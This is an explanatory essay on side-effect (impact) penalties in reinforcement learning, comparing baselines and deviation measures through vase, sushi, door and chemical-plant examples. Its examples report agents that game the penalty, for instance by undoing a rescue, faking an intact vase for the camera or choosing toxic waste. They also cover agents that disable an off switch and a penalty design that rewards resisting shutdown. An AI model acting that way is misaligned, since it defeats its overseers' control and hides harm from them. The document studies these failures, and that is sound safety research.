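# Is a side-effect penalty a second misspecified objective?

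## The penalised objective and the places where it can be wrong

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's objective, and it grows with how much the system changes the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that designers write down (the specified objective) often differs from what they want, and the agent pursues what they wrote down. Researchers call this difference misspecification, and the penalty is meant to limit the damage from it. But people also write or train the penalty, and they can get it wrong too.

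The damage consists of side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes time and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for damaging electrical sockets, walls and whatever else nobody has thought of yet. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

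In older AI research, this difficulty was called the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A program that reasons about actions by logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example that dropping an object does not affect its colour. There are a great many such statements, and somebody has to think of them all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) extends the problem to rewards, and explains that designers forget so many preferences because those preferences are already satisfied, so nobody thinks about the vase when it is already standing where it should.

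That observation is also a reason to penalise change itself. People have arranged their homes and offices to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than improve it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on several such penalties, described the aim of this research on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are hard to write out in full, and a general preference for low impact might be easier to capture.

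### The formula, and a robot in a flat

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward that a designer really wants into a task part, R_task, and an environment part, R_env. For a household robot with a box to carry, R_task concerns the box. R_env concerns everything else in the flat, whatever the robot's job happens to be that day. R_task is fairly easy to write, because the box is the reason for using the robot at all. Mistakes collect in R_env, which would have to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. So the designer writes down what they can, as R_spec, and lets a penalty stand in for the remainder:

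R = R_spec − λ · d(state, baseline)

The penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference into a number, and the penalty weight, λ, sets how much that number counts against the objective. Most proposals in the literature fit this form. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already written it in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the penalty and μ the weight.

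In a made-up example, the robot earns 1 point for carrying the box from the hall to the study and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. The straight route takes ten seconds and breaks the vase; the detour takes fifteen seconds and avoids it. The baseline is the state the flat would be in if the robot had stood still. The deviation measure counts the objects whose place or condition differs from the baseline. The count is one for the detour, because the box has moved, and two for the straight route, because the vase is also broken.

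| Plan | R_spec | d | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight route, vase broken | 0.90 | 2 | **0.90** | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| Detour, vase intact | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | **0.55** | −0.15 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save five seconds. At λ = 0.3, it goes round the vase. At λ = 1, it stays where it is, because the measure also penalises moving the box, which is the only thing the robot was asked to do. Any λ between 0.05 and 0.85 gives the behaviour the owner wants.

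The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, because the flat doesn't determine them. If the baseline were the room's state that morning, the robot would be penalised for the movement of the wall clock's hands. If the measure counted only broken objects, the robot could move the box without penalty, but it could also let the cat out of the front door without penalty. The current measure treats a smashed vase and a cushion on the floor as equally bad. Lindner and colleagues call penalising large changes a "coarse approximation" of R_env, which makes it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Amodei and colleagues had earlier made much the same point, that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

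### What λ means, and the trouble with turning it down

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that λ loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the specified objective might be misspecified. A designer sets λ near zero if they trust the objective and high if they distrust it. Lindner and colleagues add two more readings. In the Bayesian reading, the penalty encodes prior knowledge, and λ controls how far the final judgement may move from it. In constrained optimisation, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of impact at which the penalised problem has the same solution as a problem with hard limits. In general, λ also has to convert units, since reward points and displaced objects share no natural scale.

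If λ is read as a belief, the designer has to estimate the size of an error they do not know they have made. Suppose the designer of the household robot enters every reward a hundred times too large. The straight route is now worth 90 and the detour 85. A λ of 0.3 takes off only 0.6 and 0.3, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase, even though the penalty registered the damage correctly. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the reward by a constant leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged if the designer multiplies λ by the same constant, but this helps only a designer who has noticed the error. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend putting an upper bound on the goal u, at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and leaving the penalty unbounded. The agent then cannot keep offsetting a growing penalty with more success at the goal.

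Designers often choose λ by trial and error. They start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing (*RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap"), and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers could take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing and then, with the next step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning for any fixed step size and extend it to other common tuning procedures.

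This can happen in the flat. If the deviation measure also registers ten minor changes that both routes cause, such as a ruffled rug or a door left ajar, the detour has a deviation of 11 and the straight route 12. The useful range of λ then shrinks to between 0.05 and about 0.077. A designer who lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.04 will go from 0.08, where the robot stands still, to 0.04, where it breaks the vase. With forty such changes there is no useful range, because the robot stands still until λ falls to about 0.021 and then takes the straight route.

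Turner and colleagues are more optimistic, because a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. Both sides can be right. The procedure works when the safe range of λ is wide compared with the steps in which λ is lowered, but the designer does not know the width beforehand, and it depends on the deviation measure and on which plans are available to the agent. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats the trade-off as an open problem even when the penalty function is correct. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that its method adjusts while the agent runs.

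The outcome also depends on who decides how much impact to allow. Turner told AXRP (2021) that he expects competition to push firms towards allowing a little more impact each time. He thinks that with many actors deciding separately, somebody will allow too much.

### The penalty as a regulariser

A more hopeful view treats the penalty as a regulariser, a term that keeps a statistical model from following its data too closely so that it does better on new cases. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large coefficients. This is equivalent to a prior belief that the coefficients are close to zero, which only strong evidence can outweigh. The penalty guards against drawing rash conclusions from thin evidence, and isn't meant to describe the true coefficients. An impact penalty could do the same for an agent that is still learning what people want. At first the agent would help with tasks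 like laundry and dishes. The penalty would fade as evidence about human wishes accumulated, and the agent would take on something with large consequences, such as running a company, only much later.

On this view, a penalty can be wrong about cushions and still be worth having, because it is meant to keep a doubtful objective away from extremes. This answers the complaint that the penalty is just one more proxy, but it assumes that the greatest harms also count as large deviations by the penalty's measure. It also assumes that the evidence for dropping the penalty is sound, and an agent that has misunderstood people may be very confident about them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds a similar limit in penalties that keep a model close to a reference version of itself during training. These bound how much the model changes, but not in which direction.

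*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* raises a harsher objection. If the measure is to make the training objective match what people want, it has to capture basically everything they might care about, and then it is hard to see what the measure adds. Turner and colleagues would deny that it has to capture so much. They argue that an agent that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the correct goal too, even if nobody knows what that goal is. We can't tell from the formula whether this happens often enough.

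### Goodhart's law

The agent searches for plans that keep the penalty small, and this search can make a previously sound proxy unreliable. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four variants.

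In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Picking the option with the best proxy value selects partly for favourable noise, so the proxy overstates how well that option meets the goal. Every inexact measure has this fault. A robot that picks the plan with the smallest measured deviation will likewise tend to pick one whose damage the measure undercounts.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the ordinary cases where the proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low beyond their design limits. A count of displaced objects might track damage well for walks across a room but badly for a plan that locks the family out so that nothing gets moved.

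In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy or on whatever connects it to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, the robot could prop the shards up on the shelf so that they look like a vase on camera.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A penalty is also an incentive, and if the measure counts only what the robot itself touches, the robot might get a visiting child to move the vase out of the way.

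A proxy need not fail when it is optimised. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and shows that with further optimisation of the proxy the goal can rise to its maximum, stay below it, or fall to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the outcome depends largely on how often the discrepancy is very large. Optimisation stays useful if very large discrepancies are rarer than very large true values of the goal, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier. For an impact penalty, this suggests that a rare, severe error, such as rating a plan that burns the flat down as harmless, matters more than average accuracy over rugs and cushions.

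### Missed harms, needless charges and shared errors

A penalty can miss a harm, or it can penalise something harmless. The count of objects misses a deep scratch in the floor if the designer did not list the floor as an object. It penalises moving the box, and it would also penalise wiping up a puddle on the way. Shah and colleagues object to existing penalties for the second reason, since a penalty on irreversible effects also applies to the ones that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein concede the point. They write that designers want low *negative* impact, but that nobody can successfully define the negative impacts ahead of time.

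Penalising harmless effects can lead to the same broken vase as missing a harmful one. The measure counted the vase correctly, but it also penalised the forty small, harmless changes in the flat, so every errand carried a large penalty. To get any work out of the robot, the designer had to lower λ so far that the penalty for breaking the vase was too small to make the robot take a detour.

For any actual penalty, we should ask whether it is misspecified and whether its errors coincide with those of the objective. A penalty that ignores floors can still protect a vase that the objective left out, and a penalty that ignores vases does no harm where the objective covers them. The vase is unprotected when both omit it, which is more likely than chance if one person wrote both from the same idea of what is in the flat. Shared errors also matter in defence in depth, the engineering practice of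 relying on several safeguards at once. If the objective and the penalty each overlook one hazard in ten, and do so independently, one hazard in a hundred gets past both. If they overlook the same hazards, the penalty adds no protection and one in ten still gets past.

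## A vase on a conveyor belt, and what the penalty compares the world with

Researchers have changed the baseline of the impact penalty several times, and each change fixed one fault but introduced another. Much of the evidence comes from gridworlds, small simulated grids in which an agent moves one square per step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested every combination of three baselines and several deviation measures in three main gridworlds, each meant to bring out one kind of mistake.

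### The starting state and a dish of sushi

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work. This suits a room where only the robot moves. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the belt moves one square after every step and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

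They scored each agent from 0, for making the mistake being tested, to 1, for the best behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the sushi and mostly left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0 under two kinds of deviation measure. Relative reachability counts the states the agent can no longer reach, and the measure used in attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can do anything more with the dish, and both measures count that as a loss. The agent kept its penalty down by taking the food away from the customer. This is called interference, which means lowering the penalty by stopping changes that people or nature would have made anyway. Both routes to the goal earned the same reward, so even a tiny penalty could determine which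 one the agent took.

A third measure, unreachability, is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could not restore the restaurant's starting state. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum, and according to the summary post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, it worked like a penalty for moving. Krakovna later told AXRP that this result was an artefact of the gridworld.

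Interference is not peculiar to sushi. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define it by taking the task away. If the agent has no task and doing nothing still isn't its best policy, then the penalty gives it a reason to interfere. Their smallest example has two states. The world passes from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and there is no way back. The agent earns a reward for being able to reach whichever state people might later ask for. It prevents the change whenever

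F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that people will ask for each state, and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent values each step a little less than the one before. At γ = 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if people are at least a hundred times as likely to ask for state 1 as for state 0.

### The inaction baseline and the rescued vase

An obvious fix is to compare the actual world with the world that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer adds to the penalty. With this inaction baseline, every measure came close to the best possible score in the restaurant.

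Researchers define "doing nothing" in different ways. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean that nobody ever switched the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues take it to mean that the agent is present and chooses a do-nothing action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

In the next gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline, nobody takes it off, and it breaks. Rescuing the vase therefore makes the world deviate from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole.

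Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot earns 1 point when it lifts the vase off the belt. The deviation measure depends only on whether the vase is whole, and it is symmetric, so a whole vase where the baseline has a broken one is penalized as much as a broken vase where the baseline has a whole one. The penalty, including its weight, is 0.2 per step, and the robot keeps running for 8 steps after the baseline's vase has broken. If the robot keeps the vase safe, it scores 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6. If it puts the vase back on the belt in time to break along with the baseline's, it scores 1. If it does nothing, it scores 0. So the robot rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the results of one's own actions to lower the penalty.

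Lowering the penalty does not help here. With a penalty of c per step, keeping the vase scores 1 − 8c and putting it back on the belt scores 1, so the robot puts it back for any c above zero. If the effort of putting it back lowered the score by 0.05 points, the robot would keep the vase at penalties below about 0.006 per step, or below about 0.0006 with 80 steps left instead of 8. Consistent with this, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for each combination and reported the best one, and several combinations with the inaction baseline still scored 0.

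An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the same gridworld, so adding the penalty broke the vase. But the specified objective was also faulty, because it rewarded lifting the vase and gave nothing for the vase staying whole. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back. After that, the faulty reward did almost no harm, either on its own or with a starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole. The vase broke when designers combined a reward that ignored what happened to it later with a baseline in which it was already broken.

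### What the deviation measure changes

Some deviation measures count only lost possibilities. Such a measure need not penalize a robot for rescuing a vase, because the robot can still break it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested one such measure, relative reachability, and ignored how long it takes to reach a state, the vase stayed safe. When they discounted distant states, the agent put the vase back on the belt. In the baseline the vase is already broken, but a robot that has rescued it would need a few steps to break it, and the measure counted that small delay as a loss.

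In the third gridworld, a box is in the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to one side. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the starting position. Unreachability therefore takes its maximum value of 1 for both routes, as it would for one broken vase or a hundred, and the agent took the shortest route.

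The table shows which baselines led to the mistake under each measure. "Symmetric" means that gains count as well as losses.

| Deviation measure | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back | Traps the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | None | Inaction | All three |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | None | None | All three |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Starting state | Inaction | None |
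| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Starting state | None | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, symmetric | Starting state | Inaction | None |
| AUP's measure, losses only | Starting state | Inaction, in some runs | None |
| AUP's measure, symmetric | Starting state | Inaction | None |

With the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses passed all three tests but failed a fourth. In this gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the same baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or AUP's measure counted only losses, and left it alone when they were symmetric. An agent that stays on has more options than one that has been switched off, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise that gain. Symmetric measures avoid this problem,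 but they also penalise improvements, as they did in the vase example.

### The stepwise baseline, and effects that come later

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on only the latest step. Once the robot has taken the vase off the belt, the next baseline includes the vase standing safely beside the belt. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to move it back. Every measure that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the sushi and the vase gridworlds.

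Comparing one step at a time misses delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still intact after the step in which the robot lets go. When the vase hits the pavement on a later step, it would break even if the robot did nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

The usual remedy is to simulate ahead with rollouts. The agent predicts what would happen after its action if it then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start of that step. The vase breaks in the first prediction and not in the second, so the charge falls on the step when the robot lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later moments, with less weight on distant ones:

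rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the value, k steps ahead, of the quantity that the deviation measure tracks. Using the average means that a vase that takes a long time to fall still counts.

A penalty without rollouts can miss nearly all of a large effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch within its first two steps. Suppose the deviation measure depends only on how long the agent can stay on, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, comparing this with being shut down gives a deviation of 250. Comparing it with waiting one step gives a deviation of 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the second step. In their experiments, the version of AUP without rollouts disabled the switch.

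Rollouts can also overstate the danger of an action. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that jumps. In the simulation it does nothing afterwards, so it never prepares to land, and an ordinary jump looks like a bad fall. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. The pessimistic version has some merit, though, because someone might switch the agent off in mid-air.

### The door left open

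The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, even when offsetting is useful. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase indoors. We want the agent to close the door behind it.

With rollouts, the penalty includes the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, because the simulation assumes that the agent then does nothing while the wind blows in. This penalty stands even if the agent closes the door later. On the next step, the door is already open, so the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. A symmetric measure therefore penalizes closing the door, because doing so changes what happens to the vase a second time. A measure of losses doesn't penalize it, but closing the door takes time, and the agent has no reason to do it.

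The door example uses the same made-up numbers as before. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the shop. In the inaction baseline, the vase at home is whole, so the robot loses 0.2 points on each of 8 steps if the vase is broken. With the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 0.2 points once for each action that changes whether the vase will break. The better score in each pair is in bold.

| Case and plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
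|---|---|---|
| Belt: keep the vase safe (what we want) | −0.6 | **0.8** |
| Belt: put the vase back | **1** | 0.6 |
| Door: close it (what we want) | **1** | 0.6 |
| Door: leave it open | −0.6 | **0.8** |

The inaction baseline leads to the right behavior with the door and the wrong behavior with the belt, and the stepwise baseline does the reverse. In both cases the robot changes what will happen to a vase and can then change it back, and the penalty contains no information that distinguishes the cases. Keeping the vase intact is the purpose of the belt task, whereas opening the door is only a way to leave the house. Someone who knows the purpose of a task can tell which action the robot should undo, but a penalty meant to work for any task does not include that purpose.

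### A driver who does nothing

Both inaction baselines have problems when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will soon crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that with the stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash in the baseline would spill the coffee anyway. Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), gives another example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent has accelerated along a straight road toward a red light and will keep rolling if it does nothing. Hitting a pedestrian is now the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

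The ordinary inaction baseline can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues observe that if the agent takes over from a human driver in a moving car, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. A better baseline for a car would be to follow the road. But designers would have to specify that baseline for driving and a different one for running a power station, which is work a general penalty was meant to spare them.

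Krakovna told AXRP that the inaction baseline also eventually hardly seems relevant for an agent that works continuously, because the world in which it never acted grows less and less like the actual one. The problem is worse when small actions have large effects. Lindner and colleagues consider environments so sensitive that an agent changes the weather by moving about. If the penalty compares exact histories, every action appears to have an enormous effect, and there may be no useful value of λ, as with the forty small changes in the flat.

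They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing how probable each outcome is with and without the agent's actions, so that the effects of chance average out. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give an example in which averaging is wrong. A person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The robot should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and an average over both does not help. In a simulation, designers can fix the random numbers and run the same case with and without the robot, but they cannot do this in a real room.

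### Three repairs

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had come to prefer the baseline that runs from the start, because of the door example. In their paper, they derive a penalty from the reason people mind side effects, which is that people may later want to do something else in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for how well it could carry out possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. Each future task is to reach some state, and in the simplest version all states are equally likely to be the goal.

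On its own, this extra reward makes the agent interfere, because saving the sushi keeps sushi-related tasks possible. So the method adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far, and the first agent gets credit for a future task only once both have completed it. If one would need n steps and the other m, the credit is γ to the power of the larger number. When the customer has eaten the sushi in the do-nothing world, the second agent can never finish a task that needs it, so the first agent gains nothing by saving it. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In such worlds, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

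In the sushi gridworld, an exact version of the method took the dish once per episode without the second agent and never took it with the second agent. With a neural-network approximation, adding the second agent reduced the figure from 0.64 to 0.05. The approximation was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. The exact version ran out of memory on that puzzle. None of these tests covered offsetting, the old fault of the inaction baseline.

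To deal with offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues propose changing the specified objective so that the agent gets its reward in every state where the task remains done. Suppose the robot by the belt earns 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole. After the baseline's vase breaks, the robot gains 0.8 points per step after the penalty if it keeps its own vase safe, or 6.4 points over the 8 steps. It gains nothing if it has put the vase back on the belt. At the house, the robot still has a reason to close the door.

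Lindner and colleagues list three drawbacks. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm done by the finished work. Many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to resist shutdown. If somebody switches the robot off after two of the eight steps, it loses 4.8 points, although the vase is safe.

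Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a further difficulty to Krakovna. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, the point of the cure is what people go on to do with longer lives, and no designer can list all of that in a reward. Krakovna said she was not sure it was feasible. Suppose the designer rewards the delivery of a working cure and leaves out the patients who survive because of it. With an inaction baseline and a symmetric measure, every survivor counts as a deviation, and the agent can lower its penalty by making the cure unusable. The penalty and the objective can then fail together, because the penalty does the most harm where the objective is incomplete.

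For tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna suggests a second fix: restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the robot leaves it alone. On the way to the shop, the robot hasn't earned a reward yet, so the baseline still has the door shut. But if the wind starts only after the robot has reached the shop, the restart has already made the open door part of the baseline, and the robot isn't penalized for the breakage. If a task gives a reward on every step, the baseline also restarts on every step and is again the stepwise baseline. On AXRP, Krakovna called resetting the baseline "ad hoc".

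Lindner and colleagues propose a third repair that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. Anything the goal state causes counts as a result of the task, and the agent should not undo it, but it may offset everything else. The vase is whole because the robot took it off the belt, so the robot should leave it whole. The open door is not a result of being at the shop, so the robot may close it. The proposal needs a reliable causal graph and covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

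A rule based on causes alone also seems to protect too many effects. In Filan's test case, an agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes, and we would like the agent to clean up after itself. If the goal state is a running plant, the pollution is one of its effects, just as the unbroken vase is an effect of the rescue, so the rule would stop the agent from cleaning up. Krakovna thought that telling the two cases apart might require information about human preferences.

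The stepwise baseline has remained in use despite the open-door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the original reasons, that it penalizes an action only once and does not penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes AUP in similar terms, with a designated baseline action.

### Which changes the agent answers for

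Each baseline can be read as a judgement about which changes the agent is responsible for. With the starting-state baseline, it is responsible for everything that happens, including what the customers eat. With the inaction baseline, it is responsible for every difference it has made, for as long as the difference lasts. With the stepwise baseline, it is responsible for each action once and never for what it allows to happen.

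Krakovna's replies to comments on Vika's post partly support this reading. She writes that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the agent is not responsible for the death. For her, the baseline filters out what the agent did not cause and is not meant to indicate what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact rather than standards of performance.

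The car is a problem for this view. A human driver who lets go of the wheel is responsible for the crash, and an agent that is already driving is in a different position from one that nobody deployed. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which does require a judgement about what ought to happen. For a cleaning robot, Krakovna's default and their safe policy are usually the same, because a robot that stands still harms nobody. The two differ once other people depend on the agent to keep doing something.

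The rescued vase shows a different limit. The robot saved it, so the inaction baseline correctly attributes the difference to the robot. The deviation measure is what wrongly penalizes the rescue. In the gridworld experiments with undiscounted relative reachability, the agent put the vase back when the measure was symmetric and left it safe when the measure counted only losses, with the same baseline both times. The claim about responsibility is therefore only partly right. The baseline determines which differences the penalty can count, but whether a difference is penalized depends on the measure.

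Turner and colleagues treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct objective. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged, the inaction baseline fits one that processes already under way will arrange, and the stepwise baseline fits one that people keep rearranging in response to the agent. In the restaurant, the starting-state assumption is false because the customer has not eaten yet. This reading is useful because a designer can check each assumption against the place where the agent will work.

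The final table compares how the baselines and repairs handle each failure, assuming a symmetric measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on the sushi and rescued-vase cases: starting-state, inaction, and stepwise with rollouts. The other entries are based on argument rather than experiment.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi | Puts the rescued vase back | Closes the door | Further weakness |
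|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes | Penalises natural change |
| Inaction | No | Yes | Yes | Grows less relevant the longer the agent runs |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | No | No | No | Misses delayed effects |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | No | No | No | Ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |
| Inaction, with reward while the task remains done | No | No | Yes | Gives a reason to resist shutdown |
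| Inaction, restarted at each reward | No | No | Only if the vase would break before the reward | Ignores damage that comes after the reward |
| Causal proposal | No | No | Yes | Needs a causal graph and a goal state, and may protect pollution |

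## A chemical plant, and which changes the penalty counts

A penalty with a sound baseline can still fail, because the deviation measure sets how much each difference from the baseline counts. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Various reactions yield the product, each with its own mix of waste, and nobody knows them all in advance. The specified objective rewards the system in proportion to the production rate, and the impact penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline of an idle plant. That baseline is safe enough, but the penalty counts a tonne of oxygen as much as a tonne of poison. The system therefore has a reason to pick a reaction that yields a lot of product and little waste, even if that waste is toxic.

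In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system has found two reactions. The residue reaction makes 10 tonnes of product an hour and leaves 2 tonnes of toxic residue. The oxygen reaction makes 9 tonnes and releases 6 tonnes of oxygen. Each tonne of product adds 1 point to the score, and each tonne of waste subtracts λ points.

| Plan | Reward | Waste | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 6 |
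|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue reaction | 10 | 2 | **10** | **8** | **2** | −2 |
| Oxygen reaction | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | −15 | −27 |
| Plant idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The residue reaction scores 1 + 4λ points more than the oxygen reaction, so no λ ≥ 0 makes the system choose the harmless one, and raising λ widens the gap. Above λ = 5, the system leaves the plant idle.

The penalty can even cause the pollution. If the oxygen reaction made 11 tonnes instead of 9, a system with no penalty, or with λ below 0.25, would choose it. But a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it until the plant runs will stop just below 5. This looks like the most cautious setting that still gets work done, yet it makes the system pick the residue reaction.

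Krakovna and colleagues separate intended from unintended effects by what the task requires. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette but doesn't have to break a vase to cross a room, so with a suitable weight on the penalty, it breaks the eggs and spares the vase. This distinction doesn't help at the plant, because both reactions leave waste and somebody has to tell the system that poison is worse than oxygen.

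The same measure can discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system discovers a way to take carbon dioxide out of the air at no cost. We would want it to do this, but an impact penalty encourages it to leave the air alone. If the measure counts any change in the air's composition, removing 3 tonnes loses the system 3λ points and earns nothing, so the system won't do it at any λ above zero. The designer could count only what the plant adds to the air. The system could then remove carbon dioxide without penalty, but it could also remove the oxygen that the neighbours breathe.

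Both mistakes come from using the size of a change as a guide to its harm. That is reasonable in a living room that people have arranged to suit themselves, but not for carbon dioxide in the air, because nobody chose its present level.

### Counting lost options

Relative reachability measures change by the options that the agent has lost, so nobody has to rank vases or chemicals. Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

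R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent can get to y at all. If γ is smaller, distant states count as less reachable, so a vase that somebody could glue together again still counts as a partial loss. The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over all states:

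d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The actual state is s, the baseline state is s′, and |S| is the number of states. The formula subtracts separately for each state x, and taking the maximum with zero discards any gains, so new options do not make up for lost ones. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of an agent's overall control over its surroundings. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might keep the same empowerment, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the loss of the sushi.

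A small example has three states: the vase is on the table, on the shelf, or broken. In one step, the robot can move the vase between the table and the shelf or break it in either place, but it cannot mend the vase. In the baseline, the vase is on the table.

| Actual state | States the robot can still reach | Deviation at γ = 1 | Deviation at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | All three | 0 | 0 |
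| On the shelf | All three | 0 | 0.03 |
| Broken | Broken only | 0.67 | 0.63 |

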